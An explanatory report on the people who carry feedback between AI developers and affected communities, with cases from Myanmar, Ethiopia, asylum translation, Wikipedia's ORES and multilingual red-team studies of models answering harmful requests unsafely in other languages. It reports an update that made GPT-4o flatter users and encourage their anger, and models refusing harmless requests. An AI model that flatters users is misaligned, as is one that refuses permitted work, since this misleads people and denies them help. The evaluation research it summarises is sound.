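# Intermediaries Between AI Developers and the Communities Their Models Affect

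## Who are the intermediaries between model developers and users?

Intermediaries are people and organisations that carry information about a machine learning model between its developers and the communities it affects. Few have "intermediary" in their job title. They are nurses, volunteer moderators, farm advisers, and staff at charities or platform companies.

In a hypothetical case, a rural clinic offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions by text message. A woman writes that "the baby is on the road", which in her district means that labour has begun. The chatbot replies with advice about keeping small children away from traffic, and she assumes the clinic has dismissed her. If the engineers look at the exchange at all, they see a polite answer to a worrying message. Only the clinic's health worker, the intermediary in this case, knows both what the woman meant and whom to call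 at the company that built the chatbot.

The company is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the model. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. The health worker is the intermediary. The affected community is everyone whose life the model's outputs change, whether or not they use it, so it includes the baby as well as the mother.

A model's developer and deployer are often different organisations, though they can be the same, as when a social media company trains a moderation model and runs it on its own platform. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain et al., 2025) examines eight deployments in seven countries. In six of them, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran the service while a technology company did the engineering. When the work is split this way, a complaint has to pass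 from one organisation to the other before anyone can fix the model.

Official definitions cover AI developers and affected communities better than the intermediaries between them. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act as it stood in May 2026, has "provider" as its nearest term to developer. That term also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is any person or body using a system under its own authority, except for personal use. NIST's *Appendix A*, a catalogue of roles from the US standards agency, has the clearest wording on affected communities, who "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". Neither list has an entry for someone whose task is to pass information between developers and these communities. The closest role in the NIST catalogue is probably the domain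 expert, who guides designers and helps interpret outputs.

### The three main kinds

Trust and safety liaisons work in or alongside the companies that run online platforms. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the teams that decide which online behaviour is acceptable, according to TSPA, their professional association. A liaison passes reports of harm to whichever of those teams can act, which requires some knowledge of how the company divides the work. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists relations with NGOs under public policy, day-to-day moderation under operations, and machine learning models under engineering. Some liaisons work outside the company. Internews (2023), an NGO that supports independent media, described how civil society groups in the Trusted Partner programme of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, report death threats, hacked accounts or incitement through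 a channel that ordinary users do not have. This is an escalation channel, which takes a report to someone with authority ahead of the general queue.

Community moderators work inside an online community, such as a Reddit forum or Wikipedia, where they enforce the rules and represent the community to the platform. Most are volunteers. Some platforms also have employees who oversee these moderators, according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups.

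Field staff work in person wherever people use the model or are affected by it, such as on a hospital ward, in a classroom or on a farm. Sometimes there is also a second group of intermediaries, whom Dennison and colleagues call "domain experts". These practitioners work with field staff, users and developers, and tell the technical team what users need.

### Two directions

Intermediaries carry information both ways. They report the model's failures to the developer, and they explain to users what the model cannot do and what rules it applies. The health worker who calls the company about the phrase for labour may also tell pregnant patients to phone the clinic when labour starts, because the chatbot cannot do a midwife's job. Real roles combine the two tasks too. Dennison and colleagues found that volunteers for VetBot, an advice app for Indian farmers, both trained farmers to use it and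 relayed their feedback directly to the developers.

The EU's definitions provide for information to flow in both directions, but mostly as paperwork. "Instructions for use" are the provider's information for the deployer about a system's purpose and proper use. "Post-market monitoring" is the provider's collection and review of experience from a system already in use. The instructions are addressed to the clinic, so a patient learns their contents only if somebody tells her. Monitoring captures her misunderstood message only if somebody recognises it as a failure and records it.

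Intermediaries find it harder to explain a project as the number of people involved grows. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) looked at well-intentioned AI practitioners who act as brokers of information and consent for the people they involve in their projects. These practitioners were well equipped for this role when they could talk with participants, but they could not sustain it when people took part only by having their data put into a system.

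### Why the model misreads people

The cause of the chatbot's mistake probably predates the woman's message. Hers may be a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training and testing models. Even widely spoken languages can fall into this category. *Structural Silence* (2026) uses Bengali, which has roughly 285 million speakers, as its case of an underrepresented language. Support can also vary within one country. Dennison and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who works in two zones of Ethiopia. Models support Amharic, the language of one zone, to some extent, but most do not support Oromo, the language of the other, at all.

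Patients may also use two languages in one message, describing the pain in their own language and naming the drug in English. This code-mixing causes trouble for classifiers, models that sort items into categories such as urgent and routine. The team behind PROMPTS, a text-message health service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, found that off-the-shelf classifiers consistently failed on code-mixed messages, so it had people label roughly 100,000 messages by hand and trained its own classifier. That classifier estimates what the sender wants and how likely an emergency is, and uses those estimates to route the message to either a language model or a human helpdesk.

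Any classifier that detects harm will also flag some harmless items. In a health service, such a false positive may take up a few minutes of a nurse's time. On a social platform, it can get someone's post removed, and a moderator who doesn't know the language may be unable to tell that the classifier was wrong.

Developers can try to repair such errors by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developers of FarmerChat, another farm advice service, worked with domain experts to fine-tune a model on agricultural vocabulary so that it could pick out the crop names, pests and units that matter most in a farmer's question. They probably needed the experts, because mishearing *masoor*, the red lentil, as "mushroom" changes the question, and an engineer who does not know the word will not notice the error.

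### Neighbouring jobs

Several other jobs connect a model with the public without making the people who do them intermediaries, though none of the borders is clean.

Data annotators label the examples from which a model learns. They answer a question the developer has already framed, such as whether a message is urgent, and usually have no way to report that the question makes no sense in their language. It is less clear whether annotators are intermediaries when a developer recruits them for their knowledge of a place. For languages that existing models barely supported, such as Hausa and Xhosa, the PROMPTS team worked closely with field partners to annotate its training data. A partner who returns the labels with a warning about what they miss is acting as an intermediary.

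Outside testers look for faults in a model, a task that NIST classifies as "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Intermediaries mostly hear about failures from the people who experienced them. A community group that tests a model in its own language on behalf of its members is both a tester and an intermediary.

Customer support staff settle one person's problem and close the ticket. TSPA notes that sales and advertiser support teams do not usually count as trust and safety, even though they handle advertisers' complaints about abusive content. But a helpdesk can also tell developers how well a model works in a particular language. At PROMPTS, human experts handled the medical questions, and a helpdesk expert also reviewed the model's answers in Hausa until the developers had enough feedback to trust them.

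Forward-deployed engineers, technical staff whom a vendor sends to work inside a paying client's organisation, are the hardest intermediaries to classify. The arrangement has long been associated with the data company Palantir. Job postings for the role between January and August 2026 were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI set up a separate company for this work, starting with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from a firm it was buying (OpenAI, 2026). A second purchase in July increased the team to hundreds, according to *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (Axios, 2026).

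Their access makes these engineers well placed to act as intermediaries. They work alongside a client's frontline teams, and OpenAI promises clients a close connection to its research and product teams. But an engagement begins with a search for where AI can create the most value, and the engineers then choose priorities with the client's leaders and operating teams. If an engineer hears from nurses that a system misunderstands certain patients and tells the developer, the engineer has passed on a report from an affected community. OpenAI's description of the job doesn't require this. It seems fair to count such engineers as intermediaries when they do this and as consultants the rest of the time.

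### Where the idea comes from

The older term for these intermediaries is "cultural broker". According to the National Center for Cultural Competence's *What Is the Role of Cultural Brokers in Health Care Delivery?*, anthropologists coined it for middlemen between colonial governments and the societies they ruled. By 1960 the term had appeared in print as a description of Islamic teachers in Java. Its origin is uncomfortable because these go-betweens were useful to the ruler as well as to the ruled. Writers on political patronage later distinguished patrons, who control something that clients need, from brokers, who supply something that another person controls. This distinction fits AI rather well.

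Health researchers took up the concept of the cultural broker in the 1960s, and in American health care it has since become a job. MinnPost (2022) profiled Monique Nelson, who works for the health system M Health Fairview as a cultural broker at a Native American family centre in Minnesota that she has known since childhood. Design researchers have also adopted the role. In Superbloom's *Guidelines for Being a Cultural Broker*, written for research interviews, the first step is to ask the community member whether they want a broker. The next is to ask whether the broker should act as a witness, a translator of concepts, a facilitator, or someone who steps in if there is conflict. Superbloom says a broker does not have to belong to the community but must have its trust.

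Organisation studies describes a similar role in business. *Technology Brokering and Innovation in a Product Design Firm* (Hargadon, 1997) describes how designers at IDEO, whose clients came from at least 40 industries, took solutions familiar in one industry and introduced them in another where they were unknown. The related literature on "knowledge brokers" deals with people who translate between groups that lack a common vocabulary. Scholars in that field often reserve the term for people who belong to neither group, which would exclude most community moderators because they come from the community they speak for. The broader term "intermediary" includes them.

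In machine learning, "participation brokers" bring outsiders into the making of a model and turn their contributions into something engineers can use. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 of them for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*. Ten worked in academia, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. The sample leans towards academia partly because recruitment began with authors from an academic workshop. The brokers typically gave priority to a system's intended users and often had difficulty reaching people whom it affected indirectly. One said of a diagnostic tool that the project was nowhere near involving patients. Doctors who use such a tool are easy to find and have a professional reason to take part, but the patients who live with the diagnosis may never learn that a model contributed to it.

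### Three questions to ask of any intermediary

It is more useful to ask who appoints and pays an intermediary, what they can see, and what they can change than to ask their job title, which is a poor guide to what they can do.

Intermediaries' pay varies enormously. Meta's Trusted Partner programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries in February 2023, and Internews reported that Meta paid none of them for their time. Fore reports that the median advertised salary for a forward-deployed engineer is more than $188,000. So the people who bring a paying client's problems to a developer earn much more than those who pass on reports of death threats. But a salary can create a conflict of interest. The clinic pays the health worker, and the failure she reports may embarrass it.

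Intermediaries can report only what they can see. In two of the health projects that Dennison and colleagues studied, domain experts received a daily email with logs of the chatbot's conversations, so they could catch errors that no patient had complained about. The health worker in the invented clinic may have no such log, and would then depend on the woman to mention the odd reply. Other intermediaries can see a model's output but not how the model arrived at it. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes Dutch police intelligence officers in this position, who eventually replaced an algorithm's crime predictions with their own judgements.

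Intermediaries may be able to change a single answer, a rule, or the model itself. Doctors who worked with CataractBot, a chatbot for eye patients in India, checked every message before it went out, so they had full control over each answer. A volunteer moderator can act on posts within one community, while a Trusted Partner can only report them. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) explains that Meta's staff decide what happens to a reported post, and that they often bring in the Content Policy team, which writes the rules, when it is unclear how the rules apply. Retraining the model is normally up to the developer. The health worker can ring the woman back within minutes, but the next patient who writes that her baby is on the road will get the same advice about traffic until the developer changes something.

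## What goes wrong when no intermediary exists or none is heard?

A developer that hears from no intermediary has to judge its model largely by test scores, and researchers run most safety tests in English. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies and classed 189 as English-only or English-dominant. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 publications, found that Mandarin Chinese comes second, with about a tenth as much research as English. This gap matters because a model that behaves safely in English does not necessarily do so in other languages.

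### Does safe behaviour in English carry over?

In two large studies from 2026, researchers gave models harmful requests in several languages and counted the unsafe replies, with seemingly opposite results.

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For requests that a model had handled safely in English, it measured how often the same model replied unsafely in another language. Mean failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. So a developer whose model had handled a set of requests safely in English could expect at least a fifth of them, on average, to get unsafe replies in these other languages.

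The failures clustered in certain language families, though garbled translations may partly explain this. The study also does not reliably rank the models, because nine of the ten changed rank when Migone calculated the failure rate in three ways from the same replies. Migone has a commercial interest as a vice-president at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data. Welo Data (2026) announced an earlier version of the research in January, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs.

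In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages. A configuration is one model at one randomness setting, so a model can appear more than once. Each configuration received 315 requests ten times in each language, and another model, GPT-5.2, graded the resulting 1.9 million replies. Two of the researchers also graded 300 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on what was safe more than 93% of the time.

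They found that 22 of the 61 configurations were weaker in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The count of 22 probably overstates how widespread the pattern is, because if each model was tested at four settings, the Grok configurations represent only four models and the DeepSeek ones only one. The pattern also appeared on a second set of requests, where 22 of 53 configurations were weaker in English, this time including eight GPT configurations.

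Raw failure rates mix up a careless model with a difficult question. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Their formula for the chance of a safe reply is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts for how it does in the language at hand. Three terms count against the model. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is any extra difficulty of this request in this language. The multiplier α is larger for requests that separate safe models sharply from unsafe ones.

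The term of interest to an intermediary is τ, because it identifies particular requests that go wrong in a language for reasons an average would hide. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

The two studies' headline figures conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Migone's method starts with requests that a model handled safely in English, so it cannot show that the model is weaker in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 22 of 100 requests in English and to 12 of the same 100 in Bengali, which makes it safer in Bengali overall. If five of the Bengali failures were on requests it had handled safely in English, Migone's method would record five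 failures out of 78, or about 6%, and ignore the 22 English failures. The studies also used different languages, and only three of the ten that Zhang and colleagues used are low-resource.

For a developer, an English score is therefore a poor guide to other languages, since a model may do better or worse in them. Other 2026 papers support this, though their results differ even for models from the same company. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Meta's Llama fails most often in English, while the failure rate of another open model, Olmo, rises from 0% to 13.7% after translation. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a small Llama model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English but gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests in five other languages. The second test had a small sample and relied on an automated classifier for grading.

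Evidence also suggests that the gap is closing for the best models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores in English and across all four languages it tests. The 12 models without perfect scores averaged only 0.03 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the test included all four languages. A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), also found that protections were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. These results make it hard to claim that every model is much more dangerous outside English, but a clinic can't use them to determine whether its own chatbot is safe in its patients' language.

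A good safety score can also mean that the model didn't understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three of them never refused a harmful request in Yoruba, although they refused many in English. Where they did little harm in Yoruba, it was often because they hadn't understood the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for the same problem in Grok and found it in only 2.2% of cases, so incomprehension doesn't explain every good score. Someone who reads the language has to check whether the model refused a request or misunderstood it.

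Models can also be too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety verdict on a given prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, and others let unsafe material through. A developer who saw only the average could miss both problems because they partly cancel out.

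### What native speakers noticed

People who know the language need to check the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues used an existing set of requests that its makers said native speakers had translated. When speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai reviewed 945 of the translated items, they rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable faults in another 66, together 11% of the items. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model's score on that item is little evidence of whether it would help with theft.

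Mistranslation was a minor cause of the gap between languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though bad translations were over-represented among the most extreme cases. The reviewers then examined 30 flawlessly translated items with unusually large gaps and judged that 12 didn't fit the culture, for instance because they relied on American racial slurs or mentioned the FBI. In five of the 12, the request also seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in formality. Thirty items are too few to settle how much culture matters, but automated measures of translation quality would not have shown that it might.

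These faults are probably common. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found that they relied heavily on translated English prompts and made little use of categories of harm that people in the places concerned would recognise. The training data for the multilingual classifiers that companies use to screen a model's inputs and outputs also relies heavily on machine-translated English. One such classifier nominally covers 119 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), but independent tests have been less encouraging.

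Local reviewers also notice harms that the tests have no category for. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes work across 11 cultures in which models passed standard toxicity checks while local annotators judged their answers insensitive or harmful. When researchers trained the models on those annotators' preferences, the harmful answers became much less common. In a test of eight languages, factual corrections that researchers made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. So somebody needs to check a developer's fix in the language of the person who complained.

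### Four ways to lose a warning

The clinic's chatbot could keep misreading "the baby is on the road" for any of four reasons. The clinic may employ nobody who both knows the phrase and sees the chatbot's reply. A health worker may spot the mistake but have no one to tell at the company. She may report it and hear nothing back. Or the company may understand her report but decide to leave the chatbot as it is, perhaps because the district is small.

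These situations need different remedies. A clinic can hire a health worker to bridge the gap, but hiring a second won't help if the company never answers the first. Adding staff to answer reports won't help if the people who make product decisions already understand the problem and have other priorities. Few of the cases below fit entirely into one situation, and some passed through several.

### Myanmar

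In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. By then, Facebook was the same thing as the internet for most users in the country. Its ranking models chose which posts to show people, largely by predicting what they would react to. To remove hate speech, the company relied mainly on user reports and a very small number of people who could read Burmese.

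*How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (McLaughlin, 2018), an investigation in *Wired*, reports that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer in early 2014, based in Dublin. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in August 2018 that there were two in early 2015. By mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts for Myanmar's roughly 18 million users, and Facebook still had no employee in the country.

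Software could not make up for the shortage. Stecklow found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a Burmese post urging readers to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". An English-speaking reviewer relying on the tool would have seen nothing to remove. Many people also typed in Zawgyi, an encoding for Burmese letters that is incompatible with the international standard, and this made their posts harder for classifiers to process.

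Yet Facebook had plenty of warnings. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford, met Elliot Schrage, the company's vice-president for communications and public policy, to discuss hate speech and fake accounts in Myanmar. She returned in March 2014 with a representative of a Myanmar technology organisation. That July, riots broke out in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook, and two people died. In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters. He told staff that the platform risked playing the part in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda's genocide.

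Local groups also handled emergencies. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and warned Muslims of the reverse. Mark Zuckerberg later cited the episode as an example of Facebook's systems detecting a threat. Six Myanmar organisations objected in an open letter in April 2018 that they had been the "systems". They had found the messages and emailed Facebook, but by then the messages had been circulating for more than three days. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their role clear and said the company was adding dozens of Burmese-language reviewers.

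The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018, called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective". The mission had itself reported a post that branded a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with it. It reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no specific rule. Facebook did not respond to a message sent to one of its official addresses, and the post came down several weeks later only because the mission had a contact inside the company. A Rohingya villager without such a contact would probably have had little chance of getting the post removed.

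Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it agreed that before that year it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. By the time of publication, the company had 99 reviewers for Myanmar's languages. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's ranking had actively spread hatred of the Rohingya and that the company, now called Meta, knew or should have known of the danger. Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold the army to account and that feedback from local civil society guided its safety work in Myanmar.

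Few or no intermediaries were involved in the routine moderation of posts, and the UN mission's reports received no useful answer through the channel it used. The warnings of 2013 to 2015 seem closest to being overruled, because senior people heard them in person and the company continued to grow in Myanmar with a handful of reviewers. The company says it was too slow, and the public evidence doesn't fully settle whether it was slow or decided to do nothing.

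More intermediaries, such as Burmese-speaking reviewers, would almost certainly have removed more incitement, and sooner, which might have protected some people. But reviewers remove posts one at a time, while a ranking model can show the next one to thousands of users. Changing the ranking required a decision in California. It also seems unlikely that any moderation system could have stopped an army that had planned its campaign and ran its own propaganda accounts.

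### Ethiopia

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. That year, Facebook had no classifiers to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's most widely spoken languages, according to internal documents Reuters reported on in October 2021. The company said it had since introduced such tools and hired more people who knew the languages and the country.

The best-known individual case is that of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, Facebook posts named him, showed his photograph and made false accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, armed men shot the professor outside his home. According to Abrham, Facebook told him eight days later that it had removed one of the posts, and another was still online more than a year afterwards.

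The son acted as an intermediary in this case. He read the language, knew that the accusations were false, and understood what they could lead to in that city at that time. But he could report them only through the channel open to every user, and he got no answer until after his father's death. Organisations in Meta's Trusted Partner programme were supposed to have a faster route, but *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), Amnesty's report on Ethiopia, describes slow responses to them as well.

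An answer would perhaps have mattered more in this case than in any of the others. More than three weeks passed between the first posts and the killing, and a reviewer who knew Amharic and the conflict could have read the posts in minutes. Removing them might not have saved him, since people who had already seen them knew who he was, but it would have stopped the posts from reaching more people.

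Abrham Meareg and others sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor had moderated posts from the region. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case. Meta has said that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement and that it invests heavily in enforcing them. It has also said that it employs people with local knowledge and works in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

Outsiders have had trouble checking such assurances. In *Investor Alliance for Human Rights* (2023), a response to Amnesty's findings, the digital rights group Access Now asked Meta to publish how quickly it answered partners' reports, since the number of partners meant little if the programme did not work. Access Now also pointed out that LinkedIn had published estimated error rates for its automated moderation in each language, under new EU rules, while Meta had given only a general description.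 Similar figures for Amharic would at least have let outsiders see whether the new classifiers worked.

### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation tool translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police, who knew of earlier attacks with such vehicles, arrested him. They questioned him for several hours and released him once they realised the mistake. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

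Nobody acted as an intermediary, although Israel's police had many Arabic speakers. Facebook built the translation tool for people who wanted to read their friends' posts, and the police became its deployer when they used its output as grounds for an arrest. An officer who read Arabic would almost certainly have prevented the arrest by looking at the caption. This case has a clearer answer than any of the others because the error was in one phrase and anyone who knew the language could see it.

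Facebook apologised to the man and his family. An engineering manager in its language technology group said that such mistakes might happen from time to time and that the company had taken steps to deal with this one. Those steps may have fixed the translation of that phrase, but the police could still arrest someone based on a translation that nobody had checked.

### Asylum claims

Asylum applicants often have little evidence beyond their own accounts, so officials look hard for contradictions in them. *AI Translation Is Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* (Deck, 2023), in the magazine *Rest of World*, describes a Pashto speaker who had fled Afghanistan and whose claim a US court rejected. In her interviews she had said that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people with her. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who works with refugees, compared the documents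 and traced the discrepancy to an automated translation tool that had changed "I" to "we".

The woman could not have caught this unless she read English well, and an official who read only the English had no reason to suspect the tool. A competent translator at the start would very probably have removed the contradiction, though the court might still have refused the claim on other grounds. American immigration rules already require a translator to certify that a translation is complete and accurate, but this protects an applicant only if the person who signs has compared the two texts.

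When Mirkhail found the error, she could explain it to the woman's lawyers, but telling the developer was harder. Deck's account doesn't name the tool. Some tools have a "suggest a better translation" button, but it collects only an improved sentence, not the fact that a court relied on the old one. The developer therefore has no way to learn that Pashto pronouns can decide an asylum claim.

In 2019 Yeganeh Torbati of ProPublica reported on an internal manual that told American immigration officers to use free online translation services, including Google's, to read refugees' social media posts. Google replied that its service was not intended to replace human translators. The immigration agency defended social media checks as a common-sense part of vetting. Google's warning was sound, but the officers had contrary instructions from their own agency. Someone inside the agency who understood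 the tool's limits might have prevented those instructions, if the agency had been willing to listen.

### Chatbots

The public record on chatbots is thinner, partly because their mistakes happen in private conversations. In 2025, volunteers clashed in public forums with Reddit over its Answers feature and with Mozilla over a translation bot, but a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot in Hausa may never find out that it was bad.

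Much of the evidence therefore consists of tests. *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (Israel National News, July 2026) reported on research by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The research covered 800 responses from four major chatbots and found their safeguards much weaker in Persian than in English. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, argues that local civil society groups often encounter such failures long before any formal reporting system records them. This is plausible, and the Myanmar letter is a good example. But neither the Persian test nor the antibiotics example has a known victim or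 a record of who tried to warn whom.

A much better documented case, unrelated to language, comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made the chatbot flatter its users. It endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

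Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Formal evaluations looked good, though none measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impressions. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to give such impressions more weight and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

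This is the clearest example of an overruled warning, because the company itself has described the decision. The testers worked for the developer and spoke for no affected community, so they were not intermediaries in the full sense. But they had advantages that a nurse or a volunteer would lack: they were inside the company, they spoke up before the release, and the people in charge listened to them. The company still overruled them, relying on favourable figures that did not measure what they were worried about.

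## How does a user's complaint become a change in a model?

Even when a developer listens to a warning, someone has to turn it into a change an engineer can make. This work is unusually easy to observe on Wikipedia because its volunteers and engineers discuss errors on public web pages. The best-documented case involves ORES, a system that scored edits by how likely they were to be damaging.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most edits appear immediately. Volunteers called patrollers read recent edits and undo the bad ones. The various language editions received about 290,000 edits a day, and Halfaker and Geiger (2020) calculated in *ORES* that reading them all at ten a minute would take 483 hours a day. ORES, the system the paper describes, scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how likely it was to be damaging, so that patrollers could concentrate on the edits with the highest scores. By 2020 it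 had 110 classifiers for 44 languages. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, built it with a team that never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers.

### "Ha" on Italian Wikipedia

A volunteer with the username Rotpunkt had asked for the Italian ORES model and helped the engineers adapt it to the language. Once it was running, they asked him to check how well it worked. He opened a page on Italian Wikipedia where patrollers could list its mistakes, with a section for false positives, harmless edits that ORES had scored as damaging. Within several hours, he and other editors noticed that some of the mistakes were similar and began sorting them under headings.

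One heading was "correzioni verbo avere", or corrections to the verb "to have". *Ha* is Italian for "has", so it is common in encyclopedia articles. But the engineers had put "ha" on a list of informal words that all the patrolling models used, because vandals often leave English laughter on Wikipedias in other languages. ORES could therefore count a corrected verb as a sign of vandalism. The engineers removed "ha" from the list for Italian, kept "hahaha" as a warning sign, and deployed a new model. Halfaker and Geiger report a clear improvement but give no figures.

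The complaint became a fix in six steps. Patrollers noticed wrong scores, collected them on one page, and grouped them by theme. They explained what one word means in Italian. The engineers restated the complaint as an entry to delete from a list and checked the new model.

The volunteer editors came up with the idea of grouping the errors, which probably made the biggest difference. Many wrongly flagged corrections to the same verb under one heading suggest a common cause, while a single one could be chance. The editors didn't need to know that the word list existed. Halfaker and Geiger say the team might never have found the bug without the editors' help. Halfaker led the project, and the two chose their cases to demonstrate its approach, so the cases are good evidence of how a complaint can succeed but not of how often complaints do.

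In 2016, the developers used Phabricator, Wikimedia's software task tracker, to discuss retraining the model on patrollers' everyday decisions instead of relying on complaints. The discussion, *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models*, identified a feedback loop. Patrollers had seen ORES's score before deciding, so a model trained on their decisions would partly learn from its own predictions. Saved false positives would still help the developers spot trends. A later tool, *ORES-Inspect* (2024), lets editors choose a set of edits and judge whether the scores are right, which can reveal errors that nobody has complained about.

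### Explaining local meanings

"Ha" caused the same trouble in Hungarian, where it means "if". In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Don't use "ha" as an informal in hungarian*, a volunteer asked whether the fix covered only that word, and a developer asked for a review of the whole English list. The volunteer also wanted "ok" removed because it means "reason" or "cause". "Fart" needed care too, since the Hungarian words *fartő*, a part of a cow, and *fartőke*, a part of a boat, begin with it.

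The volunteer didn't understand why an ordinary paragraph of Hungarian was included among the offensive words. The developer explained that it was a test. None of the paragraph should match the lists, so if any of it did, the test would fail and the developers would know they had made a mistake. A native speaker can supply such text in minutes, and it protects the fix against later changes to the software.

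After talking to people at a Wikimedia event in Vienna about odd overlaps between languages, the developers built a general way to exclude words, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *status update june 3rd 2017* (2017). They could then stop counting "ha" as laughter in Italian and Hungarian while still counting it in other languages.

Native speakers could also catch such errors before a model existed. For Galician, a program drafted a list of suspect words, and a volunteer sorted it into "bad" words and "informal" ones, which are fine in a discussion but not in an article, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. For Chinese, a developer noticed that 和, a character on the informal list that commonly means "and", kept appearing in that day's featured article, and asked a Chinese speaker on Wikimedia Phabricator whether the list was wrong. Someone who doesn't read Chinese could notice the problem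 but would need a speaker's help to identify the cause.

Some contributors wanted each Wikipedia to keep its own word lists, which would have removed the engineers from routine corrections. An objection in another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator was that well-meaning editors often added bad entries to such lists, causing more false positives. A developer suggested that volunteers control the lists while an engineer imports each new version by hand and checks whether the model's test results get worse.

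Sometimes the explanation changed what the model predicted. When the engineers first discussed "damaging" edits with patrollers, they learned that the word covered both vandalism and honest mistakes, often by newcomers, that patrollers wanted to answer kindly. The team therefore built two models, one for damage and one for good faith. This took much more volunteer labour than deleting a word, because editors had to label a sample of edits by hand. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Complete itwiki edit quality campaign* shows that the labelling task for Italian Wikipedia had the lowest priority in July 2016, and that the developers raised it to medium only the following April.

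### Finding the part at fault

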